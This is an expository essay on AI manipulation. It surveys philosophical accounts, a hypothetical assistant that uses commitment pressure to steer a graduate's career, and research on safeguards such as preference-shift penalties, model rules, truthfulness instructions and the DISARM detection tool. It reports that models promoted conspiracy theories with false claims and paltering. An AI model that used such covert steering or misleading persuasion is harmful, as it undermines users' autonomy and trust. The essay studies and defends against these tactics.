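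Noggle judges influence by the influencer's own ideal, so he accepts that a sincere bigot who stirs up racial fear isn't being manipulative. He compares the bigot to someone who sincerely says that the earth is flat, and so isn't lying. We can still condemn the bigot for holding the view. The comparison is fair, but it would excuse a lot. It would not be manipulative for an advertiser who truly believed that a car makes people attractive to use any image to say so, or for a developer who truly believed that everyone should teach to build the small-steps assistant.

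*Interpersonal Manipulation* objects that the account also misses pressure, since nagging needn't give anyone a false belief or an unfitting emotion. It says the account "fails where it matters most", on the norms that manipulation breaks. Noggle's 2025 book replies that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. A parent who gives in to nagging and buys the phone still thinks the child shouldn't have one. The reply fits a graduate who would rather stop tutoring but can't face telling the assistant. It fits less well when giving in is sensible, as it may be reasonable to buy the phone to have a quiet house.

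### Indifference to reasons

Klenk looks at how the influencer picks a method. A manipulator uses whatever works, without caring whether it shows the other person any reason to do, think or feel what the manipulator wants. Klenk first called this "carelessness" but now, in *Rethinking Manipulation*, prefers "indifference", because the older word suggested that manipulators are lazy, and many plan with great care.

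This account covers the father and the rival at work even if neither hides anything. It also applies to some true statements. The philosopher Claudia Mills says that manipulators are interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a salesperson who quotes an accurate statistic only because it closes deals would be suspect. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, describes a historian who states only facts, in a neutral tone, but has picked the ones that flatter a favourite figure. An AI system that gives 37 claims in 14 minutes because longer lists persuade more people could be manipulative on this view even if all 37 were true.

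A problem for this account is that people influence one another all the time without thinking about reasons. Someone who wears a suit to an interview wants to make an impression, though the suit is little evidence of how they will work. A defender could accept that the suit is harmless manipulation, as Cohen would, or could limit the account to matters on which the other person ought to be weighing reasons and the influence makes that harder. The limited version seems better because it excludes the suit, which interviewers expect and can allow for, but still covers an assistant that steers someone's career according to what will keep them using it.

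### When the thing that changes is a goal

The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Adopting goals is the hardest of these to assess. We can check a belief against the facts and a decision against what the person wants, but a person's ultimate goals are what we normally check other things against. In the autumn, a strong wish to teach would have failed Noggle's standard for desires, because it would not have matched what the graduate thought they had reason to do. By spring, the assistant has changed both the wish and the opinion, so they match again and the graduate looks perfectly rational.

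In the series *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems can increasingly cause such changes. People's values shift as they grow up, and people sometimes set out to change their own values, which the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration. For example, someone might take a class in classical music hoping to learn to love it. So a test of whether a change is legitimate would be useless if it condemned every change.

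Ammann's own test is how far the person determines the change for themselves. A change is illegitimate if the person has no real part in directing it, or if something seriously impedes their ability to notice where it is going and correct it. A recommender system that gradually narrows what people watch does badly on both points, because viewers take no active part in the change and the order of the recommendations makes it harder to reverse. Ammann also imagines an assistant that gets better at predicting what its user wants for dinner by training them to want burgers every night. This could happen without any intent to change the user, because predictable people are easier to serve.

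Preventing a legitimate change can be wrong too. An assistant that recorded the graduate's aim as accountancy in September and never mentioned anything else would have interfered with their freedom to find a different aim. Ammann connects this to what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse. People who start measuring something they care about tend to stop noticing whatever the measure leaves out, as when students chase grades and lose their curiosity. The graduate's assistant counts hours of tutoring, so after a few months the goal of helping people understand things could easily become a goal of tutoring for six hours a week.

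The test is one of degree, which suits the subject, but it has a weakness because people use their current values to decide whether to change course. If the assistant has already made the graduate care about teaching, the graduate may still be fully able to turn back but see no reason to. Consistency pressure makes this worse because it directly reduces their willingness to turn back. It therefore matters both whether the graduate could have stopped and whether anything, such as a week without a report, prompted them to consider stopping while they still had doubts.

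#### The objection that ultimate values stay the same

Some people deny that the problem exists in this form. They say that we would never want to lose the values we really hold for their own sake, and that what looks like a change in those values is a change in our views about how to achieve them. On this account, the graduate always wanted to be useful, but used to think accountancy was a decent way to live and now thinks teaching is a better one.

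If people's ultimate values never change, the ethical question is easier, because we can ask whether teaching serves the graduate's deeper aim. But the claim is hard to test. If we call a value ultimate only when it never changes, the claim is true by definition and we learn nothing about people from it. If it is a claim about psychology, its defenders have to explain the apparent counterexample of someone who took up tutoring for the money and would now do it unpaid. They tend to concede that people are muddled about which of their values are ultimate and that their values drift, so they are describing what people's values would look like if they were better organised.

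The practical stakes are also similar either way, since someone can waste ten years on the wrong means. In one version of the objection, our ultimate values include views about how our other values should change. This version is close to Ammann's position, because it gives people grounds to complain when an AI system changes their lesser values in a way they would reject.

### Whether later approval settles it

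The graduate's later approval may not show that the assistant did nothing wrong, even if they are happy teaching at thirty and wouldn't go back to their old goal.

A person's approval of a new goal is evidence that it suits them only if they would have been less likely to approve of a goal that didn't. Suppose half of the new goals an assistant encourages suit the person, and people who try a goal under ordinary conditions end up approving of it 90 per cent of the time when it suits them and 30 per cent of the time when it doesn't. Then three quarters of the people who approve have a goal that suits them. But if the assistant's method makes 95 per cent of people approve whether or not the goal suits them, only half of those who approve have a suitable goal, the same share as among everyone. These figures are invented, but approval is uninformative whenever a method produces it regardless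 of the goal. The formal model of changing preferences has the same flaw when it counts only a person's final preferences.

Some later approval still has value. Parents and teachers also shape the values by which their children later judge them, and if that disqualified a judgement, nobody's approval of anything would count. Approval should count for more the more closely it depends on whether the goal is good. A graduate who has taught for five years, met accountants and had some bad days at work has had far more chances to change their mind than one who answers a survey in the app the day after a cheerful check-in.

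Earlier disapproval can't settle the matter either. In the autumn the graduate had never taught anybody except a younger brother, so a refusal then would have been poorly informed. People can also approve of the goal but object to the method. Susser and colleagues imagine somebody whose lifelong bad habit vanishes overnight, and who is delighted but also confused and suspicious about what happened. That suspicion is worth taking seriously, because someone who comes to love teaching may still object to how they were made to love it.

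### Hard cases

#### A commitment contract

Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. In a modern commitment contract, a person likewise sets a goal and agrees to a penalty, usually financial, for missing it. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered bank clients in the Philippines an account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a savings goal they had chosen. Of those offered the account, 28 per cent opened one. After a year, savings among everyone offered the account had risen by about 80 per cent relative to a control group.

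None of the accounts gives much reason to object to this contract. The client knows how it works, and it pushes them towards what they already think best. It is an odd case for Ammann's test, though, because it works by making it hard for the client to change course. The best reply is that directing one's own life includes choosing to give up, for a limited time and purpose, the freedom to change one's mind. A contract to teach until retirement would be much harder to defend because it would last so long.

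People can be harmed by a contract they chose freely. In another Philippine experiment, John (2020) found that 55 per cent of the people who took up a commitment savings product defaulted and lost money. Those most likely to default knew they had trouble with self-control but underestimated how much. They suffered outcome harm without any obvious process harm, the reverse of the lie that worked out well. If a bank saw those results and kept selling the product unchanged, its customers would also have a complaint about the process.

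#### Help to stop smoking

Suppose a man has decided to give up smoking. On day nine he tells his AI assistant that he is going out to buy cigarettes, and it replies, "On Monday you told me you don't smoke any more. Is that still who you are?" This is consistency pressure, but it supports a decision he made himself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case in which a friend manipulates a woman into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. The manipulation arguably supports her autonomy. But another way would have been better, which suggests that something is still wrong with the manipulation even if it is justified overall. Both may be true because it weakens her control for an evening but strengthens it for the rest of her life.

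On Noggle's account, the smoker's assistant isn't manipulating him, since it is trying to bring what he wants back into line with what he thinks best. Susser and colleagues would object if it hid what it was doing, because they think covertly steering people harms them, even when it is towards ends they have chosen. For Klenk, whether the assistant is manipulating him depends on why it chose its words. "You said you wanted to be able to run with your daughter" reminds him of a reason, while "Don't break your nine-day streak" works just as well on someone with no reason to continue the streak. Uber uses a similar tactic on its drivers. Susser and colleagues report that when drivers try to log off, the app reminds them how close they are to an earnings goal.

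Pressuring the smoker is easier to justify if he asked for it. Suppose he tells the assistant on Monday to hold him to his word and to ignore him if he wavers. It seems reasonable for the assistant to ignore his objections for an evening. But if he still wants the reminders to stop after a good night's sleep, continuing them would put his earlier wish above his current one only because it came first.

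#### A nudge

A cafeteria manager puts fruit at eye level and cake on the bottom shelf. Susser and colleagues think this arrangement is plausibly manipulative because it influences people without their awareness, but say it may be justified. They don't object to nutrition labels, which help people think. Noggle considers the arrangement harmless if the manager believes that health deserves more of the customers' attention.

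Some influence on people is unavoidable, but that doesn't justify every way of influencing them. Defenders of nudges often point out that something has to go at eye level on a shelf. In response, the encyclopedia gives the example of a man on a crowded underground train, who can't help bumping into people but isn't entitled to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, an assistant that lists careers has to put one first, which will have some effect, but it can shuffle the list rather than choose the order for that effect. Arranging the shelf to influence customers is easy to forgive because little is at stake and they can easily reach down for the cake.

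#### A therapist

Conditioning bypasses argument about as completely as any method can, but Noggle still calls it therapy when a psychologist uses it to give patients desires that match what they believe they have reason to do. A woman who is terrified of flying and wants to visit her son in Canada doesn't need statistics about air crashes. She wants to be rid of the fear, and she can stop the treatment at any point.

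But some patients come because they don't know what they want, as the graduate did, and the therapist's questions may then help create the answer. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a relationship. A therapist who steered an undecided patient towards the therapist's own favourite career would betray a role that patients trust, whereas a recruiter who did so would be doing what people expect of recruiters. An assistant that people consult for impartial advice has a role closer to the therapist's, regardless of its terms of service.

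#### An emotional appeal that fits

Describing starving children in vivid detail may move someone to give when a table of mortality rates would not. Noggle doesn't count this as manipulation if the speaker is trying to make the listener as sad as the facts warrant. McKenna goes further and argues that such an appeal can give people reasons without stating any. A film about factory farming with almost no narration shows viewers why they might object to the practice, and a viewer who changes their mind has responded no less rationally than someone who followed a formal argument.

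McKenna's point weakens the contrast between reasons and other influences. When a pupil finally understands fractions and grins, the graduate's pleasure is a response to something real about teaching. If the assistant says that the pupil will be heartbroken unless the graduate comes back, guilt is fitting only if that is true and nobody else could take over, and most library tutoring schemes can find another volunteer.

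### Systems without intentions

Noggle and Susser and colleagues define manipulation as something people do intentionally. But the small-steps assistant may have no intentions at all, and its developers may never have thought about careers. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries different notifications and layouts and keeps those that increase some measure, such as time spent on a platform. Such an algorithm could easily settle on tactics we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them.

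One response is that no manipulation has occurred, because nobody intended it. That is consistent but hard to accept, because the users are in the same position as if somebody had. A second response is that such systems manipulate only in a looser sense, or exert an influence that resembles manipulation. This avoids the puzzle about machine minds, but it leaves open whether manipulation in the looser sense deserves the same blame.

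On Klenk's account, manipulation doesn't require an intention to mislead. A system is indifferent in the relevant way if it selects its messages for their effects and nothing in it tracks whether they show people reasons. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* also looks for influence that is non-accidental, which seems the right way to rule out the weather, which is indifferent too. A wet November might put the graduate off walking to the library, but that isn't manipulation, since rain doesn't fall because of its effect on tutoring. If training made weekly check-ins more frequent because they brought users back, however, the check-ins are there because of what they do to people.

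Another approach focuses on the person affected, as users would. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* argues that someone's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way, and that because technology can make injustice possible, it can leave people manipulated whether or not it has any agency. But this replaces a dispute about manipulation with one about injustice, and it isn't obvious that a graduate who drifted into teaching has suffered an injustice.

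If a system can't be held responsible for what it does, we have to ask who should be. The answer is simplest when somebody gave the instruction. If a manager told the assistant to recruit teachers without saying so, the manager used the software to manipulate the graduate. More often, a company wants something general, such as returning users, and trains a system to get it. Baron argues that a person who aims to get someone to do something, and is reckless about how, is manipulating them even without realising it. A company that rewards a model for retention and never checks how the model achieves it fits that description well. The encyclopedia mentions a similar possibility, that a system is manipulative when its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation.

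If nobody could have foreseen the effect, perhaps nobody is to blame for the effect on the first few hundred users, much as a manufacturer may not be to blame for a defect that no test could have found. That excuse no longer holds once complaints or research reveal the pattern. Noggle thought manipulation was a poor candidate for punishment because outsiders can rarely tell what a manipulator was thinking. Companies are easier to judge than individuals in this respect, because a developer's training targets and internal test results are written down.

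### The graduate's winter

None of these accounts settles whether changing the person's goals is wrong in the small-steps version, because each depends on a fact that the story leaves out.

| Where the wrong lies | The missing fact | When the assistant's conduct would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | What the graduate knew about the purpose of the steps | If the assistant was steering them towards teaching and they couldn't easily have found out |
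| A faulty state of mind | What whoever designed the steps believed | If the designer thought teaching a poor choice for the graduate, or meant them to feel bound by a promise that didn't bind them |
| Indifference to reasons | Why the assistant used small steps | If it used them because they keep people coming back |
| Harm to interests | How the graduate's life goes | If they end up worse off, most clearly if they are worse off by the standards of both autumn and spring |
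| Loss of self-direction (Ammann) | Whether the graduate could steer and turn back | If stopping became hard, or nothing ever prompted them to consider it |

Some of the steps are also easier to defend than others. The hour of tutoring is the easiest on any of these accounts, because it lets the graduate find out what teaching is like and leaves them free to dislike it. The line about who they are is more doubtful. The assistant's prompt tilted the answer, and the assistant then treated one sentence written on one afternoon as a settled fact about them. The weekly reports are the most troubling, because they teach the graduate nothing about teaching and make it embarrassing to stop.

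Suppose the graduate hated the tutoring and carried on because of the reports. Carrying on would be a mistake made against their own judgement under Noggle's later account, and the reports would be an obstacle to turning back under Ammann's test. If the graduate loved the tutoring, the reports may have made no difference, and the only remaining complaint is that the assistant was willing to use them. Whether that complaint is serious depends on what one means by process harm, because the assistant was still disrespectful even if the reports did not damage the decision.

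Small changes would have met most of the objections. The assistant could have said in the autumn that small commitments tend to change how people see themselves, and asked whether the graduate wanted to proceed that way. It could have dropped the reports after the first month. It could also have suggested spending an afternoon in an accountant's office as well, to give the graduate the same chance to become interested in accountancy.

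## Safeguards in AI systems and for their users

How carefully a real assistant treats someone like the graduate depends on how its developers train it, what rules they give it and what they check before release. Users can also partly protect themselves. Most existing safeguards target lies, threats and emotional pressure, and it is often unclear whether they would also catch commitment pressure.

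### Mechanisms and mitigations

El-Sayed and colleagues mapped the ways language models persuade people so that developers could match safeguards to them. They ranked six mechanisms by their risk of process harm. Outcome harms are harder to rank because they vary so much between people. An assistant that persuades users to count calories might help one user and harm another who is already underweight.

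| Mechanism | Examples | Risk of process harm | Where it could appear in the small-steps version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | False authority, posing as a human | Higher | Hiding a payment from a training college |
| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, threats, pressure to conform | Higher | Nowhere |
| Anthropomorphism | Saying "I", simulating feelings | Intermediate | Making the weekly report feel owed to somebody |
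| Trust and rapport | Flattery, mirroring the user | Intermediate | Praising each week's tutoring |
| Alteration of choice environment | Defaults, decoys, selective facts | Intermediate | Suggesting a trial of teaching but none of accountancy |
| Personalisation | Remembering details about the user | Lower | Quoting the graduate's own line back to them |

El-Sayed and colleagues' map has no separate entry for commitment pressure. The most similar entries are in the lower rows, so a developer who worked down the list would reach them last. The researchers do warn that long interactions allow persuasion in steps too small to notice, and they call the map a starting point, so an entry for commitment pressure would be easy to add.

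Most of the mitigations they list were still proposals in 2024. Classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, were among the more developed. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, had built some to detect fearmongering, scapegoating and attempts to turn people against outsiders. A classifier that checked one message at a time would not flag a polite request for an hour's tutoring, but one that checked the whole winter's messages together might detect that the requests were growing.

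Developers can also have human raters give lower scores to manipulative replies during training, but El-Sayed and colleagues point out that raters may not notice manipulation and may even like it. Developers could avoid relying on raters by examining a model's internal workings, but most research of this kind has used smaller models and isolated only a few specific behaviours.

### Penalising changes in preference

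Another approach is to measure how much a system changes what people want, then train it to cause less of this change. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) worked out a way to do this for systems that choose which posts or videos people see.

Researchers can start by predicting how a new recommender system would change users' preferences before anyone deploys it. Because nobody can observe preferences directly, they assume that people are more likely to choose items they value more. They then train a model on records of what users saw and chose, and use it to simulate how the same users' preferences would develop under the new recommender.

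The next step is to compare this development with a baseline, a course of change that the designers trust. The function r(xₜ; u) measures how much a person with preferences u would value xₜ, the item the user chose at step t. If uₜ is the user's actual preferences at that step and bₜ is what they would have been on the baseline, the distance from the baseline is the expected sum of r(xₜ; uₜ) − r(xₜ; bₜ) over all the steps. The distance is large when users value items they would not have valued if their preferences had followed the baseline.

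Carroll and colleagues use two baselines. One is the person's initial preferences, u₀. The other is "natural" preferences, nₜ, which are those the person would have developed if the system had shown them items at random. In training, the system then maximises the sum of

r(xₜ; uₜ) + v₁r(xₜ; u₀) + v₂r(xₜ; nₜ)

where v₁ and v₂ set how much the baselines count. In the experiments, all three terms had equal weight.

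The experiments used simulated users, whose true preferences the researchers could look up. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated users.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans far ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
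| Plans far ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted system pushed users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. By their original preferences, users would have got no value from what they ended up watching. The penalty largely prevented this, even when the system had to learn from estimated preferences instead of true ones. However, value measured by users' current preferences, which stands in for engagement, fell by about 30 per cent, a loss many companies would be reluctant to accept. The high sum is also less impressive than it looks, because the penalised system was trained to maximise exactly that sum. It shows that a system can learn to stay near the baselines, but not that those baselines are the right ones.

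The invented ratings from the graduate's worked example show why the baseline matters. Suppose that without the assistant the graduate would still have wanted to be an accountant, so both baselines are the autumn self. Over two seasons, accountancy help scores 30, weekly tutoring 22 and pressure to volunteer −10. Each further season adds 15, 13 and 2, so accountancy help stays ahead. The penalty rules out the pressure, as intended, but it also means the assistant would never suggest the tutoring, even if the graduate would have come to love it.

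A natural baseline is meant to allow for changes that people would have made anyway. Ideally, it would be the course taken by someone who could see every option and choose freely, and random recommendations are a rough substitute. A chat assistant has no such substitute, because random replies wouldn't show how the graduate's goals would have changed naturally over the winter. Without the assistant, the graduate would still have parents, friends and probably another company's assistant. A graduate who starts out undecided also has hardly any initial preferences to use as a baseline instead.

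This method is useful against commitment pressure because a penalty on changed preferences would apply however the change came about, whether through a series of small requests or a lie. It would also apply to a good argument, so developers would need some other way to let people learn. Changed goals are also hard to measure in practice. Carroll and colleagues admit that their "preferences" describe behaviour in the moment and don't capture what people want in the long term. To penalise a changed goal, a developer would need records of what people were working towards over months.

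### Rules for the model's behaviour

Developers also write documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's document for Claude, which it calls a constitution, defines manipulation as trying to influence people's beliefs or actions "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Claude may use evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion, but not "persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases". Anthropic treats avoiding manipulation as part of honesty. Manipulation isn't among the seven things Claude must never do under any circumstances, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties, but Anthropic wants honesty to be almost as strict a requirement.

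In the graduate's case, these rules would allow the hour of tutoring, which is close to a demonstration. The line about who they are is harder to classify. The wish to be consistent looks like a bias when it keeps someone in a career they dislike, but people also depend on it to keep their promises. The weekly reports might break a separate rule against encouraging engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. Anthropic accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, so whether the reports break the rule depends on what the graduate would think of them on reflection.

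Anthropic also gives Claude a rule of thumb that it is a warning sign if Claude is trying to influence someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable sharing, or that it expects would upset them if they found out. This would catch a secret payment from a training college. It would do less to stop check-ins that became common only because training rewarded them, since Claude might not be trying to influence anybody. The rule also doesn't specify when the person finds out. A graduate who would have been upset to find out in October might be delighted to find out the following spring, so the rule would give no warning if Claude predicted the later reaction.

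OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version organises its guidance around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) promised not to let its models be used for manipulation or "undermining human autonomy".

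A rule about strengthening people's ability to choose seems to fit the graduate's case better than a ban on deception. It would favour suggesting a trial of both careers and count against reports that make it embarrassing to stop. But it leaves a lot to the model's judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers too clear-cut to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

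Newsroom America reports a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. This is sensible in general, but it might strengthen commitment pressure. Suppose the assistant prompts the graduate to write that they help people understand things, stores the line, and later treats it as evidence of their preferences. It would then be steering them towards teaching by following wishes it had helped create. A rule to give less weight to statements the assistant had prompted would reduce this problem.

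### Thresholds for release

Before releasing a model, developers can also test how well it manipulates people. Google DeepMind has added an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks from advanced models. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the level as a way to track models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company's tests build on its nine studies of manipulation and have covered models including Gemini 3 Pro.

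King gives no figure for how much influence would put a model at this level, and choosing one would be difficult. Success in one subject didn't predict success in another, so a model could be poor at selling supplements but good at selling investments, and an average across subjects might hide the danger. King also notes that behaviour in these controlled studies doesn't necessarily predict real-world behaviour.

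The tests would probably miss the small-steps method, since they cover one conversation and don't count commitment pressure as a cue. One graduate's change of career is also far from severe harm, though the same influence on millions of users might be severe. King says the company will next study audio, video, images and models that act on their own. A follow-up after several months would do more than those studies to detect changed goals.

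OpenAI took a different approach in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework and said it would address persuasion through the Model Spec and its rules on how customers use its models. Such rules can forbid a method even if its effects are weak, which makes them suitable for methods that work in small steps. But they don't measure how much influence a model has, which a threshold test is at least meant to do.

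### Instructions to tell the truth

Developers can also instruct a model not to manipulate people. El-Sayed and colleagues recommended this as cheap and simple but warned that such instructions can be fragile. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

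Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a language model that argued either for or against it, and rated their belief again. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o.

| Version of GPT-4o | People | Change in belief when it promoted the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when promoting |
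|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be truthful | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

The developer's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, but one instruction to be truthful cut the promotion of conspiracy theories by about two thirds and hardly affected the arguments against them. This is encouraging because such an instruction is easy to add.

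The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15 per cent of the conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory, despite being told to. It often argued against the theory once it began listing accurate facts, and in these conversations belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, the model did promote the theory but was only 64 per cent as effective as the standard version. A rough calculation suggests that each effect accounts for about half of the drop.

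The model could still mislead people without lying. It picked out suggestive facts, left out their context and placed true statements side by side so that they implied something false. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, and point out that fact-checkers can't flag accurate claims. Anthropic forbids Claude to create false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements, but compliance with that rule is harder to check than whether each sentence is true.

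The fourth experiment tested whether newer models would hold back without being told to. The researchers assigned each of 1,272 people to one of four models and told the models they could invent evidence. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to promote the theory in only 21 per cent of conversations, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 followed it in 88 to 97 per cent, and belief rose by 16 to 23 points. About 41 per cent of Claude's claims were false, even though Anthropic wants Claude to "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone". A written rule is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do, and developers have to test the behaviour itself.

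#### Influence that makes no claims

A truthfulness rule applies to claims, but the small-steps assistant works mainly through questions and requests. When it does make a claim, such as "You told me you help people understand things", the claim can be accurate and may still mislead, because the graduate wrote that line in answer to a question that invited it. An assistant could therefore mislead the graduate all winter without failing a fact-check.

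In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o had trouble promoting the theories truthfully because about nine in ten of them were false. But teaching is a reasonable career, so an assistant could keep recommending it without saying anything false.

Correction has the same limit. When Costello and colleagues had a model rebut the false claims that GPT-4o had made, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. This wouldn't work for the graduate, because there is nothing false to rebut. The closest alternative would be to tell them that the assistant's question had shaped the line, and ask them to write another starting from a time when they solved a tricky problem. No one knows whether that would undo the question's influence.

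A content rule that covered commitment pressure would have to limit what an assistant asks people as well as what it tells them. For example, a developer could stop an assistant from asking people to describe who they are unless the task needs it, or from following up on a commitment unless the user asked for reminders. These rules would be easy to check in transcripts. They would also make the assistant less useful to people who want to be held to a plan, so users would need a way to opt in.

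### A tool that exposes tactics

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested DISARM, a tool that points out manipulation during a conversation. They had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. About half used an ordinary chat window, and the others used one with DISARM.

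After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM interrupted with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it put a small tag under any reply that used a manipulative tactic, labelling the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users who clicked on the reply saw the manipulative phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, how it might be affecting them and what hidden aim it might serve. A summary, designed like a nutrition label, counted the tactics used so far.

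People without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, while people with it moved 3.3 points, or 78 per cent less. People with DISARM also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less, but their intention to follow its advice fell by less. About 40 per cent of their messages showed no resistance, and they challenged the chatbot's statements about six times as often as its motives.

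This is much better than the result in the writing experiments, where warning people about a biased assistant made no difference. DISARM gave people more information than a warning, because it identified particular phrases and explained their purpose. But the experiment compared the whole tool with no tool, so it can't show whether the explanations were needed or the opening notice would have been enough. People who have just read that a chatbot is manipulating them might also report less change than they feel. The researchers took the ratings straight after the conversation, so it isn't clear how long the protection lasts.

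DISARM displayed the tactic that the chatbot had recorded while planning each reply. It didn't detect tactics from the text itself, which is the main obstacle to using it outside a laboratory. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately on a set of 100 replies, with scores from 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with them was close to chance, at 0.01 to 0.11.

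A company that wanted to hide its aims would be unlikely to supply such a record. The tool might still suit a developer whose business customers give its model their own instructions, since the developer could see those instructions and warn users about them. It could also warn users about commitment pressure if the instructions told the assistant to build commitment through small requests. If the assistant picked up the habit in training, there might be no plan to display. Tagging a friendly question about last Saturday's tutoring would then require a detector that doesn't yet exist.

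Smith and colleagues also worry that a tool like this may reassure people enough to keep them talking to a manipulative chatbot when they would do better to leave.

### Untested proposals for users

Other proposals rely on users to watch themselves. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest habits for each stage of a conversation with an AI system. Before starting, people would decide whether to use the system as a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner. During the conversation, they would ask for the strongest counterargument and treat certain patterns, such as asking the same question in new words, as a sign to stop and look for alternatives. Before acting, they would check with an independent source and, for important decisions, wait a minimum time. These habits draw on research into how people monitor their own thinking, but Lopez-Lopez and colleagues offer them as a framework and report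 no experiment.

Some of this would help the graduate. Someone who had decided in October that the assistant was a brainstorming partner might wonder in December why they were reporting to it. The rules about acting fit this case less well, because they get stricter as the stakes rise. Spending an hour at the library is a low-stakes decision, and so is adding a second. The first decision that would clearly call for a delay is applying for teacher training, and by then the graduate has spent months becoming someone who teaches. A better rule would apply to the whole series of decisions, for instance by requiring a fresh look at the original question every fifth request.

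Waiting may also do little by itself, since the effect in the lawn-sign experiment survived a gap of two weeks. A pause would give the pressure of the conversation time to fade, but it wouldn't necessarily change a person's new view of themselves. It would probably help more if they used it, for example, to talk to an accountant or reread the goals they wrote down before opening the app. An experiment could compare an empty pause with one in which people reread their original goals.

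Disclosing the assistant's aims is another common proposal. Telling people only that they are talking to an AI system could make them less wary, since people in Tomaino and Jung's studies argued back less when they thought their partner was a chatbot. For the graduate, a useful disclosure would come with the first request and name that request's likely effect. A system can give that disclosure only if its developers know about the effect.

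Easy withdrawal means people can stop without explaining themselves or facing a plea to stay. It should help most when they keep going out of obligation. A developer could make check-ins lapse after a month unless the user renews them, so the graduate wouldn't have to tell the assistant they were giving up. If they had really come to see themselves as a teacher, they would probably carry on tutoring anyway, so the lapse would do no harm.

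A company could test this fairly simply by randomly assigning people to check-ins that either continue or lapse by default, then counting how many were still pursuing the activity three months later. If far fewer carried on after a lapse, the company would have to ask those who stopped whether they had lost interest or had wanted the reminders and forgotten to renew them.

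## Laws against manipulative AI

Laws against manipulative AI matter because developers can drop their own safeguards when those become inconvenient. The most direct is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has banned a short list of AI practices since February 2025. The first practice listed, in Article 5(1)(a), is harmful manipulation. The European Commission published guidelines on the bans in the same month, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* examines them in detail.

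A practice breaks Article 5(1)(a) only if it meets several conditions. The first is that somebody has put an AI system on the market or into use. Any public chat assistant meets this condition, but the others are harder to meet.

### The technique

For the ban to apply, the system must use a technique that is subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative". Subliminal techniques work below conscious awareness, for example by flashing images too briefly for people to notice or masking words with other sounds. Deceptive techniques mislead people in ways that undermine their free choice. The Commission doesn't count a model's accidental falsehoods as deceptive, as long as the provider has warned users about them. Purposefully manipulative techniques exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make a person easier to influence.

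The ban can apply even when people know about a technique, if they can't resist it, so it avoids the main weakness of definitions that require manipulation to be hidden. The Commission reads the word "purposefully" broadly enough that a system can break the ban even if its provider intended no harm, unless the effect was incidental and the provider took proper precautions. The ban could therefore cover manipulative habits that a model picks up in training without its provider intending them.

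The graduate's small-steps assistant didn't flash images or lie. But the wish to stay consistent could count as a cognitive bias, and a regulator could reasonably argue that the weekly reports exploited it. One of the Commission's examples also involves growing requests, from an AI toy that keeps children playing by encouraging them to complete increasingly risky challenges. However, that example illustrates a separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), which protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social and economic situation, not because they are undecided about a career.

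### The distorted decision

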